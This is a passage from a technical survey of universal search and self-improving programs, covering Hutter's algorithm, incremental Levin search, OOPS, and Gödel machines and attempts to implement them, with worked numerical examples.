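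The constant *c_p* accounts for the time spent finding the proof. There are fewer than 2^(*l*+1) proofs of up to *l* bits, and checking each one takes on the order of *l*² steps. The first process gets a tenth of the time, which multiplies the total by 10. Another factor of 4 covers the possibility that the third process is running a slower program when the first process finds the proof.

The constant *d_p* is about as large as Levin's factor, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound, which is usually tiny. For example, the standard way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes at most 2*n*³ steps, and a computer can calculate 2*n*³ almost instantly. If there is an undiscovered method that takes *d* × *n*² log *n* steps for some number *d*, and a proof of this exists, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies matrices in 5*d* × *n*² log *n* steps plus a constant.

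That constant is much too large for any practical use. Even if the proof had only 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, *c_p* would be more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". But the search for proofs does not depend on the input, so the algorithm can save its progress and take these steps only once, whereas Levin's factor applies again to every new puzzle.

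The advantage over Levin's search depends on having a bound that is quick to calculate. Without one, the algorithm can use a program's own running time as its bound, but the factor then rises from 5 to 5 + *d_p*. Hutter's example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The theorem doesn't help with problems that lack a precise specification.

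Hutter's comparison also leaves out programs that are fast and correct but have no proof. Some restriction like this is unavoidable, since Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that certain problems have no fastest program.

The word "shortest" in the paper's title refers to a second theorem. Building Hutter's algorithm around the shortest program that provably solves the problem adds a fixed number of bits and gives the same kind of time guarantee. A single program can therefore be close to the shortest and, on large inputs, close to the fastest.

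Hutter's algorithm can never put itself on its own list of programs. It gives right answers only if the formal system never proves anything false, so a proof inside the system that the algorithm always agrees with *p*\* would also prove that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. Hutter's argument that the algorithm is correct therefore has to be made outside the system.

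### Learning from examples

A spam filter cannot prove that its answers are right, and nobody can check them on messages that have not arrived. But a wrapper can estimate the filter's error rate, as in cross-validation. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) uses such estimates to extend Levin's search to learning algorithms.

The universal learner receives *n* labeled examples and a time limit, such as *n*² steps. It takes the first log *n* programs in a list of all programs and runs each one on 99% of the examples until the time limit. Each program may output a predictor, such as a spam filter. The learner tests every predictor on the remaining 1% and returns the one with the fewest errors.

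Let *G*(*n*) be the average error rate of some other learning algorithm that obeys the time limit. For large enough *n*, the average error rate of the universal learner is at most

*G*(0.99*n*) + 15 × √(log log *n* / *n*)

The first term arises because the programs train on only 99% of the data. The second accounts for the risk of picking the wrong predictor because of chance errors in the test, and is small because the universal learner tests so few programs. If the best learner's error rate falls in proportion to *n*^(−α), with α below 1/2, the universal learner's error rate falls at least as fast, and the universal learner needs hardly more time.

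The universal learner is limited by data, whereas Levin's search was limited by time. To reach program number *k* in the list, the learner needs more than exp(*k*) examples, and *k* grows exponentially with the length of the program. With a million examples, it tries about 20 programs, none longer than four bits. A one-byte program is at least number 256 in the list, so the learner needs more than 10^77 examples to reach it. Nakkiran points out that with enough data the learner would run a program containing the exact weights of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and fine-tune them on the examples.

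This result is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learner is best for every source of data. Those theorems show that, for a fixed number of examples, there is a source on which the learner does badly. Nakkiran fixes the source and the competing algorithm first, then lets the number of examples grow. For any given number of examples, there can still be sources on which the universal learner does badly. He calls the result a theoretical curiosity and takes it as a warning against judging learning algorithms only by what happens when *n* is extremely large.

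### Making it practical

Levin's factor depends on the prior probability of a good solver, and the prior need not give all short programs the same probability. Solomonoff proved that the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method if the prior contains everything known about the problem and only trial runs can reveal how long each candidate takes. He warned that this does not solve most of artificial intelligence, because somebody still has to put all that knowledge into the prior. He compared the job to building an expert system, in which programmers turn a specialist's knowledge into rules.

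Schaul and Schmidhuber keep Levin's search as it is and change the language of the programs it searches. They give short codes to routines that are useful for the problem, and they can leave out combinations that make no sense. If a puzzle solver's main routine takes 3 bits instead of 40, every program that uses it once becomes 2^37 times as probable. A poor choice of codes slows the search by at most a constant factor, as long as the language can still express the same programs.

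Every such choice gives up some generality. If the language can express every program, the factor is enormous. If it contains only one program, with a code of zero bits, finding that program requires no search, but it is useful only if it happens to solve the problem. Schaul and Schmidhuber regard the trade-off as unavoidable and aim for a language between these extremes. They cite earlier searches of this kind that found small neural networks and solved mazes.

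The programs can be copies of the same solver. Many solvers make random choices, determined by a starting number called the seed, and finish quickly on some runs and very slowly on others. Schaul and Schmidhuber give half of the time to the first seed, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. Suppose a solver is equally likely to take 1 second or 1,024 seconds. A single run takes 512.5 seconds on average. By their formula, sharing the time among seeds reduces the average to 12 seconds, because at least one of the first few seeds will probably produce a 1-second run.

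They tested the approach on 100 satisfiability problems, half of which had no solution. Their language contained a guessing solver and a systematic one, like those that GambleTA used. The systematic solver got a third of the time, the guessing solver with its first seed got another third, and all its other seeds shared the rest. This split guarantees that the approach takes at most three times as long as the better of the two solvers. In the test, trying several seeds also helped on problems that only just have a solution, where a single unlucky seed can waste a lot of time.

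A factor of 3 is tolerable, but this language can express only two solvers and their seeds, so the search could not have found a new solver. To make the language universal again, Schaul and Schmidhuber suggest adding all other programs, with longer codes. A new solver would still take extremely long to find unless its code were short. The time shares also stayed the same throughout, whereas GambleTA adjusted its shares as it went. Schaul and Schmidhuber also propose letting the probabilities change with experience, so that instructions that helped solve earlier problems become more probable in later ones.

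## How can universal search learn from problems it has already solved?

Plain universal search keeps nothing from one problem to the next. After ninety-nine sliding-tile puzzles, it starts the hundredth with the same prior probabilities as the first and runs the same useless programs again. An *incremental* search changes the prior after every success. Suppose a solver is 50 bits long, and 30 of those bits encode a routine that earlier solutions also used. If the system gives that routine a 5-bit code, the solver shrinks to 25 bits. For a solver that runs for one second, the longest possible search falls from 143 million years to about four years.

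Making some programs more probable usually makes others less so. If the next problem needs one of those others, the search takes longer than it would have without learning. Learning therefore helps only if the programs that solve the problems have something in common. Most possible pairs of programs don't, but people rarely pose problems at random, and a teacher can choose them so that each solution helps with the next.

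### Solomonoff's guiding distribution

In Solomonoff's design, a problem consists of inputs and their correct outputs, and the machine looks for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. It writes candidate functions symbol by symbol in a language such as Lisp. A *guiding probability distribution* gives the probability of each possible next symbol. At first, if the grammar allows *k* next symbols, each has probability 1/*k*. Levin's search then tries the candidates as usual.

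When the search finds a solution, the machine adds it to a list of all solutions so far and compresses the list. A compressor saves space by predicting each symbol and giving short codes to the probable ones. The search then uses the same predictions as its guiding distribution for the next problem.

The simplest way to predict is by counting with Laplace's rule, which makes the probability of a symbol proportional to the number of times it has occurred, plus one. If a language has four instructions, and one of them accounts for 9 of the 16 instructions in past solutions, its probability rises from 1/4 to (9 + 1)/(16 + 4), or 1/2. The added one keeps every instruction's probability above zero. Solomonoff preferred prediction by partial matching, a compression method that also uses the preceding symbols and so can learn where an instruction is useful as well as how often.

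In his worked example, testing the right program takes 10^(−6) seconds and the program's probability is 10^(−16), so the search takes about 10^(−6)/10^(−16) = 10^10 seconds, or 317 years. That probability corresponds to a code of about 53 bits. Halving the code's length would raise the probability to its square root, 10^(−8), and reduce the search to 100 seconds. Compressing the code to a third of its length would reduce the search to about a fifth of a second.

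Are such factors realistic? One version of partial matching compressed a 71-kilobyte Lisp file by a factor of 6.33, but much of that came from shortening long function names, which doesn't help find programs. Solomonoff guessed that the rest of the compression would still give a factor of more than two and perhaps as much as three. That factor is an average over a long file that people wrote. As he acknowledged, short texts compress less well, so the machine gets the full benefit only late in its training. The next solution may also differ from the old ones in the part that takes longest to find.

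Levin's guarantee still holds when the probabilities change, though its constant factor changes. *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (2011) points out that each update in effect replaces the programming language with a new one, in which code that has worked before is shorter.

### Choosing the problems

The machine can learn only from problems that it manages to solve, so somebody has to arrange them in a sequence it can follow. Solomonoff measures the difficulty of each step by its *conceptual jump size*, which is the time needed to test a solution that the trainer knows, divided by the probability that the machine currently assigns to that solution. The machine will take roughly this long at most, and may be quicker if it finds a better solution than the trainer's.

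If the jump is too large, the trainer can put easier problems in between. Suppose a solution consists of two 20-bit routines and each test takes a microsecond. Searching for all 40 bits at once takes about 2^40 microseconds, or nearly 13 days. If the trainer first sets two problems that need one routine each, the machine finds each routine in about a second. If the update then gives each routine a 5-bit code, the combined program has only 10 bits, and finding it takes about a millisecond.

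Solomonoff describes two ways to write such a sequence. The trainer can start from the language's basic instructions and work up. Alternatively, the trainer can start from a hard problem with a known solution, break the solution into simpler functions, set a problem for each, and present these problems in reverse order. Solomonoff worked mainly on elementary algebra, beginning with the evaluation of expressions and simple equations. Later in training, the trainer will no longer understand the machine well enough to calculate the jumps, and must use its successes and failures to judge what it has learned, as a teacher does with a human student.

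He thought these techniques were enough to build a true artificial general intelligence. If the machine failed to learn, the trainer would have to repair the training sequence or the update method. That makes the claim hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a badly chosen sequence. His paper reports no experiments. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a partial implementation whose updates also pick out frequent subprograms and common programming idioms. The updates worked as expected on toy problems, but this is weak evidence that they would keep working over a long training sequence.

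Solomonoff called all of this Phase 1. In this phase, the guiding distribution changes, but the method of updating it and Levin's search stay the same. Phase 2 would add problems with a time limit, such as finding the best round trip through a set of cities that the machine can find in ten minutes. Improving the guiding distribution is a problem of this type. For example, the trainer could ask for the update method that makes past solutions most probable and takes less than an hour to run. The machine would then be improving its own ability to solve problems, and a success would shorten its later searches, including those for still better update methods. But the problem statement has to define what counts as a better distribution, so the evaluator would still come from outside.

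### Undoing what did not pay

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, built a simpler learner and added a safeguard against harmful updates. In their *adaptive Levin search*, each position in a program has its own table of probabilities, one for every instruction that could stand there. When the search finds a solution, the system moves each table toward the instruction that the solution used. If an instruction had probability *P*, its new probability is

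*P* + γ(1 − *P*)

and the system multiplies the probabilities of all other instructions at that position by 1 − γ. The learning rate γ is a number between 0 and 1.

With nine instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of the successful instruction rises from 0.111 to 0.289, and the probability of each of the others falls from 0.111 to 0.089. After one success, a successful program of four instructions becomes about 46 times as probable. A four-instruction program with none of those instructions in the same places becomes about 41% as probable as before.

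Nothing in this rule checks whether the change helps with later problems. The *success-story algorithm* adds that check. It records checkpoints, each consisting of the time and the total reward so far, and it saves the old value of every probability that the system changes afterward. From time to time, it runs the following test:

1. Calculate the average reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and since the checkpoint before it (or since the start, if there is none).
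2. If the first rate is higher, keep all changes and record a new checkpoint.
3. Otherwise, restore the probabilities to what they were at the latest checkpoint, delete that checkpoint, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a system gets one unit of reward for each puzzle it solves. It has been running for 1,000 seconds, has solved 20 puzzles, and has two checkpoints.

| Measured from | Puzzles solved since then | Seconds since then | Puzzles per second |
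| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The start | 20 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| Checkpoint A, at 400 seconds | 16 | 600 | 0.027 |
| Checkpoint B, at 800 seconds | 5 | 200 | 0.025 |

The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes every change made after B. It then compares A with the start. A passes, so the algorithm records a new checkpoint at 1,000 seconds. The changes made between A and B stay in place for now, but they must pass later tests too.

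The clock never stops, so time spent learning counts against the system. Each rate also runs up to the present, so an early change gets credit for rewards that followed later changes it may have helped produce. This makes the test a rough measure of whether earlier learning has helped later learning, which matters for recursive self-improvement.

The system runs only once and measures each change only once, so its test of whether a change helps is rough. A useless change can survive because the next few problems happen to be easy. If the problems keep getting harder and the rewards rarer whatever the system does, the algorithm will throw out useful changes too. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this limit and say the method makes little sense in such an environment.

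### The maze experiment

They tested the learner in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. The agent could sense only whether the squares in front of it and to its left and right were free. Its language had nine instructions. Eight had the form "walk forward until the left side is free, then turn left", and the ninth jumped back to repeat earlier instructions. The maze had seven goals, each farther from the start than the one before. The system had to find goals 1 to 4 for ten rounds, then goals 1 to 5 for the next ten, and so on up to all seven.

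The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, that each method took to find all the goals in the first round of each stage. The two adaptive methods carried their probabilities over from stage to stage.

| Goals | Plain Levin search | Adaptive Levin search | Adaptive search with success-story algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 1 to 5 | 1,024 | 487 | 345 |
| 1 to 6 | 10,530 | 192 | 85 |
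| 1 to 7 | 27,820 | 289 | 230 |

By the last stage, the full system was about 120 times as fast as plain search, but it had already practiced the first six goals, so this comparison overstates its advantage. With all probabilities reset at the start of each stage, the system needed 405,000 steps for the seven goals and was still nearly 70 times as fast. When it carried its probabilities over between stages, it completed all 40 rounds in 873,000 steps, while plain search needed 39 million steps for one round of each stage.

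The success-story algorithm improved on adaptive search in every row, but by much less than adaptive search improved on plain search. At the end of the run, only 63 changes remained, compared with 996 when the system ran without the algorithm. After goal 5, for instance, the probabilities fitted the shortest program for that goal so closely that the system had trouble finding goal 6. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the search for goal 6 got faster.

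Learning also slowed the search in some cases, which the algorithm failed to prevent. On the four easiest goals, both adaptive methods were slower than plain search. On goals 1 to 5, the full system needed 345,000 steps when it carried over what it had learned and 237,000 after a reset, so practice on the first four goals had made the fifth harder to find.

The figures are for the best of 95 learning rates and don't include the computation spent trying them all. In practice, the greater benefit of the success-story algorithm may be that it made the choice of learning rate less important. With the algorithm, the system reached every goal in acceptable time at every learning rate, whereas carry-over alone worked only at small rates.

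In this system, only the probabilities can change, while the update rule, the search and the reward-rate test are fixed. In a second design, Schmidhuber and colleagues let the update rule change too. Its language has an instruction that raises a chosen probability by 15%, which the system combines with ordinary arithmetic and jump instructions. The probabilities being changed therefore also determine how often the system changes itself, and where.

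This system learned to calculate (*x* + *y* − *z*)^8 after a series of easier formulas. It took about 10^8 attempts, whereas random search would need about 10^17. Of some 500,000 changes it made to itself, about 200 were still in force at the end. It made changes far more often soon after the start and less often once there was little left to learn. Another instruction let it postpone the next reward-rate test until it had collected a few more rewards. This protected recent changes for a while, but the system could not alter the test itself.

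### Keeping old solutions unchanged

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) objected that his earlier method used an arbitrary learning rate and that its updates could greatly lower the probability of a program needed for the next problem. His new system, OOPS, avoids this by storing every successful program in memory that nothing can overwrite. Later programs can call a stored program, or copy it, edit the copy and run the result.

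The language includes instructions for calling stored solutions from the beginning. While the store is empty, a program that tries to call an old solution fails. Once the store contains a solution, the same program may succeed. Adding solutions to the store does not change the probability of programs that never use it.

For each new problem, OOPS divides its time into two equal parts:

- One half goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful program. OOPS runs them only on the new problem.
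- The other half goes to programs that start from scratch, which it has to run on all the problems so far.

The first half can skip the old problems because instructions added to the end of the stored program never run on them and so cannot spoil the result. OOPS adds an instruction only when execution moves past the program's last one, and the stored program solves the old problems before that happens.

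Within each half, OOPS uses Levin's search with doubling time limits. If a program solves the problem in *t* steps and has probability *P*, Schmidhuber puts the total search time at no more than about 8*t*/*P*. The 8 comes from a factor of 2 for splitting the time, another for the doubling, and another for restoring the computer's memory after each failed program. (Counting the doubling as 4, the worst case for plain search, would give 16*t*/*P*.) Old solutions therefore add little to the search time if they are no use, and if they are useful, *P* may be far larger than it would be for a program written from scratch.

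OOPS can also alter its search to some extent. The opening instructions of a program can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, so when OOPS tries different openings, it also tries different ways of searching for the rest of the program.

### The Towers of Hanoi

The main test was a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program can generate all of these moves. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it.

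OOPS had a language of 73 instructions, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs. After a week on a personal computer, it had solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for at most three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier task, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for every *n* from 1 to 30.

For *n* up to 5, OOPS kept adding instructions to its previous program, and the result was long and clumsy. For *n* = 6, the other half of the search was quicker, and after about 0.3 days it found a new five-instruction program that calls itself and works for every *n*. The remaining 24 problems then took about 20 milliseconds.

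OOPS then solved the puzzle for one disk in less than a millisecond and for two disks after more than a day. About three days into the run, it found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also worked for any other number. Running this program on all the puzzles up to 30 disks took most of another day. According to Schmidhuber, the planning programs of the time usually failed above 15 disks, because they searched through sequences of moves rather than through programs.

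The first three of the ten instructions raise the probability of every instruction in the stored program for ones and twos. The other seven define the recursive procedure, and four of them also occur in the stored program. The complete program has a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11). Without the first three instructions, the last seven have a probability of 4.5 × 10^(−14), about 2,000 times lower. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier training made the search roughly 1,000 times as fast, so that it took days instead of years.

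Reusing the old solution in this way helped only because the programmer had already made such reuse more probable. Before the Hanoi problems began, he had raised the probabilities of six instructions by hand, including all three opening instructions. If all 73 instructions had started out equally probable, the paper's formula would give the ten-instruction program a probability of about 2.5 × 10^(−17). The last seven instructions alone would have had a probability of 9 × 10^(−14), so reusing the old solution would have made the search much slower.

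Schmidhuber adds in an earlier version of *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that previous solutions did not help the search for the five-instruction program. The experiment therefore contains only one case in which a solution to one kind of problem helped with another kind. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help in a longer and more varied sequence of problems.

OOPS cannot make up easier problems for itself. If the sequence of problems it is given is badly chosen, working through them can take longer than solving the last one directly. The store of old code also becomes harder to use as it fills up, because picking out the right piece takes a longer program. OOPS also has to return everything to its starting state after a failed attempt, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible with a real robot.

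Faster computers allow only slightly larger jumps between problems. Schmidhuber calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, could find a further 200 bits of program in one minute if the program takes 10^20 steps to run. A further 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

A program in OOPS can change only the search for its own remaining instructions, and the change ends when OOPS moves on to another program. The programmer sets the equal split of time, the doubling limits and the test for a solved problem, and no program can change these or the stored solutions.

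## How could a system replace itself as a whole?

A system that could replace all of its code, including the parts that stay fixed in OOPS, would need a way to tell when a replacement is worth making.

Suppose a puzzle solver takes 10 seconds per puzzle and a new program would take 6. Finding and testing the new program takes 15,000 seconds. The replacement saves time overall if

number of future puzzles × saving per puzzle > cost of searching, testing and switching

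The new solver saves 4 seconds per puzzle. If the switch itself takes almost no time, the new solver makes up the 15,000 seconds spent finding and testing it after 15,000 / 4 = 3,750 puzzles. The old solver would take 37,500 seconds for that many, and the new one would take 22,500. If only 2,000 puzzles remain, replacing the solver takes 7,000 seconds longer overall than keeping the old one.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly in advance, because the search might fail, and a failed search can take as long as a successful one. If the chance of finding the 6-second program is only 50%, the search is worth starting only if more than 7,500 puzzles remain.

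The 15,000 seconds spent searching are gone whatever the system does next, so they shouldn't affect its decision to switch. If switching takes 2 seconds, the new program makes up that time on the very next puzzle. But the system could also keep searching, in case it finds a program that takes 4 seconds. A rule for self-replacement therefore has to compare switching now with searching longer.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

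In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that makes this comparison itself and rewrites its code only after proving that switching is better. At the start, its software consists of an *initial solver* and a *proof searcher*, which share the running time. The initial solver can be any existing program. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that it is useful. A rewrite can affect any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the code that divides the time.

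What counts as useful depends on a *utility function*, which the programmer supplies. It is usually the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its lifetime:

*u* = expected value of *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

Here *t* is the current time step, *T* is the last one, and *r* is the reward at each step. A machine that solves puzzles might get one unit of reward for each one it solves. It solves fewer puzzles during an hour spent searching for proofs, so the utility function accounts for the time spent searching.

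The proof searcher reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the rewards, and any costs of computing or acting
- the environment, as far as the programmer knows how it responds to the machine's outputs
- the initial software, bit by bit
- the utility function
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation

The machine holds a complete description of its own software, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

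The machine uses universal search to find proofs, trying programs called *proof techniques* that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof, so searching through programs can be much faster than going through all proofs in order of length.

Six special instructions control the proof. They add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, delete a theorem to free memory, store a proposed rewrite, turn the current contents of part of memory into a theorem, or check whether the proof is finished. None of them can add an incorrect step, so the machine doesn't need to verify the proof afterward.

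The instruction that reads memory lets the machine use observations as well as deductions, which helps because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. The reading routine uses memory of its own, so it can change what it is meant to read. If that might happen, the instruction does nothing.

The searcher is looking for a *target theorem*, which has the form

*u*(state at time *t*₁ with switchbit = 1) > *u*(state at time *t*₁ with switchbit = 0)

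The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs the proposed rewrite, a program called the *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine keeps running its current code and searching for other rewrites. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and preparing the switch take time.

### One rewrite from start to finish

Suppose the puzzle solver stores the positions it has visited in a list and scans the whole list whenever it reaches a new position. A faster routine would use the position itself to calculate where in memory to look. The machine could adopt the faster routine as follows:

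1. A proof technique writes a switchprog that overwrites the old routine with the new one and then restarts the solver and the proof searcher.
2. From the axioms about the software and the hardware, it derives that both routines always give the same answer and that the new one takes fewer steps.
3. From the axioms about rewards and the environment, it derives that the faster solver will earn more reward over the remaining lifetime, even after the time lost to the switch, and that searching longer before switching would earn less.
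4. At step 7,900,000, it completes the target theorem for *t*₁ = 8,000,000 and calls the check instruction.
5. The check instruction confirms that the theorem has the right form and that enough time remains. It sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed *t*₁, and runs the switchprog.
6. The switchprog overwrites the routine. The solver continues at the higher speed, and the searcher looks for the next rewrite.

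The slow routine could also be part of the proof searcher, such as the code that tests whether a rule of inference applies to a theorem. The steps are the same, except that the benefit now depends on what the searcher will find later, which is hard to calculate. Schmidhuber points out that the proof only has to establish which utility is higher, not what either one is. He suggests that making a subroutine of the searcher twice as fast may be easy to justify because the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, but he does not write out such a proof. If the machine found one, the rewrite would benefit every later proof search, making this a case of recursive self-improvement.

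Other rewrites might change the share of time spent on proofs, or add proved theorems to the axioms so that later proofs are shorter. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher. It could also improve its hardware. Suppose it has 100 years and spends the first 10 building a faster computer, with no reward in the meantime. Its total reward will be higher if the new computer lets it collect reward at more than 100/90, or about 1.11, times the old rate.

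Small rewrites are often easier to justify than a complete replacement. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the details later.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

A system that accepts the first improvement it finds could miss a better one. But Schmidhuber proves that if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it carries out after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for its proof searcher to produce a different rewrite later.

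The proof is short because the target theorem already contains the comparison between switching now and continuing to search. With the switchbit at 0, the machine keeps searching and may switch to something better later. The utility of that option includes the rewards from every rewrite it would find and carry out. The machine therefore has to prove that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search, with those later rewrites included.

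For example, suppose the machine has 20,000 puzzles left and its utility is higher the sooner it finishes them. It splits its time equally between solving and searching, and it has already found the 6-second solver. Finding a 4-second solver would take another 15,000 seconds of search, which is 30,000 seconds of elapsed time because of the equal split. After that, the machine would use all its time for solving.

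| Choice | Puzzles solved during the search | Time for the rest | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the 10-second solver and keep searching | 1,500 | 18,500 × 4 seconds | 104,000 seconds |
| Switch to the 6-second solver and delete the searcher | No further search | 20,000 × 6 seconds | 120,000 seconds |
| Switch to the 6-second solver and keep searching | 2,500 | 17,500 × 4 seconds | 100,000 seconds |

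Switching from a 10-second solver to a 6-second one and deleting the searcher is worse than leaving the software alone, even though the new solver is faster. The target theorem is therefore false for that rewrite, though it is true for the rewrite that keeps the searcher.

The table assumes that the search would find a 4-second solver. The machine doesn't have this information and can use only what its axioms imply about its own future searches. Proving a target theorem is therefore much harder than proving that one routine is faster than another.

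A proof that a change is useful must take into account its effects on later changes, including any harmful ones, because the utility function counts all rewards until the end of the machine's lifetime. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the current one, so it can't simply adopt a function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

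In the theorem, "globally optimal" means optimal compared with what this proof searcher would produce later, not with every program that exists. If a 1-second solver exists but the searcher would never find it, the machine could settle for a 6-second one without contradicting the theorem.

The axioms have to be true as well as consistent. If an axiom understates how long the computer takes to read from its disk, the machine could correctly derive that a rewrite is useful, carry it out, and become slower. Real hardware also makes errors. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should prove statements that hold with some probability, and treat no theorem as certain.

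### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. The machine never makes a useful change if it cannot prove that the change is useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the usefulness of a rewrite can be one of them. One can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem.

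Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property, but a Gödel machine doesn't need a method that works for every program. Schmidhuber adds that the machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime, whereas Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs.

The proof is sometimes easy. Suppose the initial solver needs an extremely long setup phase before it acts, and the environment gives the greatest reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the setup and start pressing.

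Most useful proofs are probably longer, and their length matters because the initial searcher has the same constant factor as universal search. Suppose the right proof technique consists of ten instructions, each chosen from a set of 64, and runs for 1,000 steps. Its probability is 2^(−60), so the bound of 4*t*/*P* is about 4.6 × 10^21 steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second and gives half of them to the searcher, this could take 290,000 years. A faster searcher would shorten the wait for later proofs, but the machine has to find the first proof with its initial searcher. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems a programmer should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them.

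In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) is not troubled by the limits of proof. He repeats his earlier argument that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". Humans can't find a proof that doesn't exist, but they don't usually wait for one before making a change. A programmer who makes a puzzle solver faster runs it on some puzzles, checks the answers, and keeps the new version. This may occasionally be a mistake, but a Gödel machine would pass up every good change that it couldn't prove useful.

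### Comparison with Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's algorithm also uses proofs to switch to faster programs, but it cannot change its own proof searcher. Its huge constants are therefore fixed, while a Gödel machine can reduce such constants if it proves that doing so is useful. Schmidhuber estimates that they typically far exceed 10^1000.

Hutter's algorithm also has to prove more than a Gödel machine does, because its proofs must cover every possible input, not only what affects the machine's utility. If a Gödel machine has an axiom that all future puzzles will have at most 15 tiles, it can adopt a solver that fails on larger ones.

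Hutter's theorem gives an explicit limit on the running time, but the Global Optimality Theorem doesn't establish how soon the first rewrite will come or how much it will help.

The two designs can be combined by using Hutter's algorithm as the initial solver. If the proof searcher uses half of the computing time, the combination is half as fast as Hutter's algorithm until the first rewrite, but its running time grows at the same rate. The machine can replace Hutter's algorithm if it proves that something else is better.

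### Attempts to build one

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked out a version of the Gödel machine that a programmer could build. They wrote a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, for a new language in which running code can inspect and change itself. A scheduler written in this language switches between the solver and the proof searcher, and a rewrite may replace the scheduler too.

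The searcher can prove a target theorem in two ways. It can generate theorems from the axioms until one has the right form. Alternatively, it can start from a candidate rewrite, such as a standard technique for making code faster. It then copies the machine's current state into a sandbox, an isolated area of memory, and runs the copy with and without the rewrite until it can show which is better or the time for the switch has passed. Running the copies resembles a test, but the machine can't run its whole future in advance, so it still needs a proof about the part it hasn't simulated.

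Steunebrink and Schmidhuber claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver is always harmless. They argue that before the first rewrite, the searcher only takes a fixed share of the time, such as 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. But the old solver could use the faster computer too. Until the first rewrite, the 10-second puzzle solver effectively takes 20 seconds per puzzle, and if no rewrite ever comes, the slowdown is permanent. They also warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead the machine toward a poor program.

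*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview, describes Steunebrink's Sleight, a system for running self-reflective programs. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and can interrupt the program between any two blocks. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program can look at or change its own variables and its list of unfinished procedure calls. It can easily disable itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

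Sleight uses a single interpreter, the program that runs the code. Earlier designs were based on the idea of an infinite tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below and can change how it works. Sleight imitates the tower by keeping the saved states of interpreters on a stack. It moves up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and moves down by putting the current state on the stack.

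Steunebrink considered it a solved problem to let a program inspect and change itself at any moment, but the problem of producing the proofs remained open. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program could reason about them. Theorem provers normally work on subjects that don't change, whereas a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself, with limited time and memory. Nobody knew how well existing provers would work under these conditions, and Steunebrink named Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, as a possible obstacle. He did not report any rewrite that the system had proved useful.

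Steunebrink also told Muehlhauser that he was "not too optimistic" about starting an ultimate algorithm and just waiting for results. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, testing and correcting them along the way, and was working on a separate project of that kind.

A system can rewrite its running code or build a changed copy as its successor. Steunebrink saw risks in both. A system that damages its own running code may be unable to recover. If it builds a copy instead, it can study a version that isn't changing, but it may be unable to stop a powerful successor that turns out to be flawed.

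Researchers still use the Gödel machine as a theoretical model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts it to a self-improvement program for language models to carry over the optimality guarantee. The adapted version treats the axioms and the utility function as read-only data, while Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite both. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the name but uses tests instead of proofs.

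### Replacement by test

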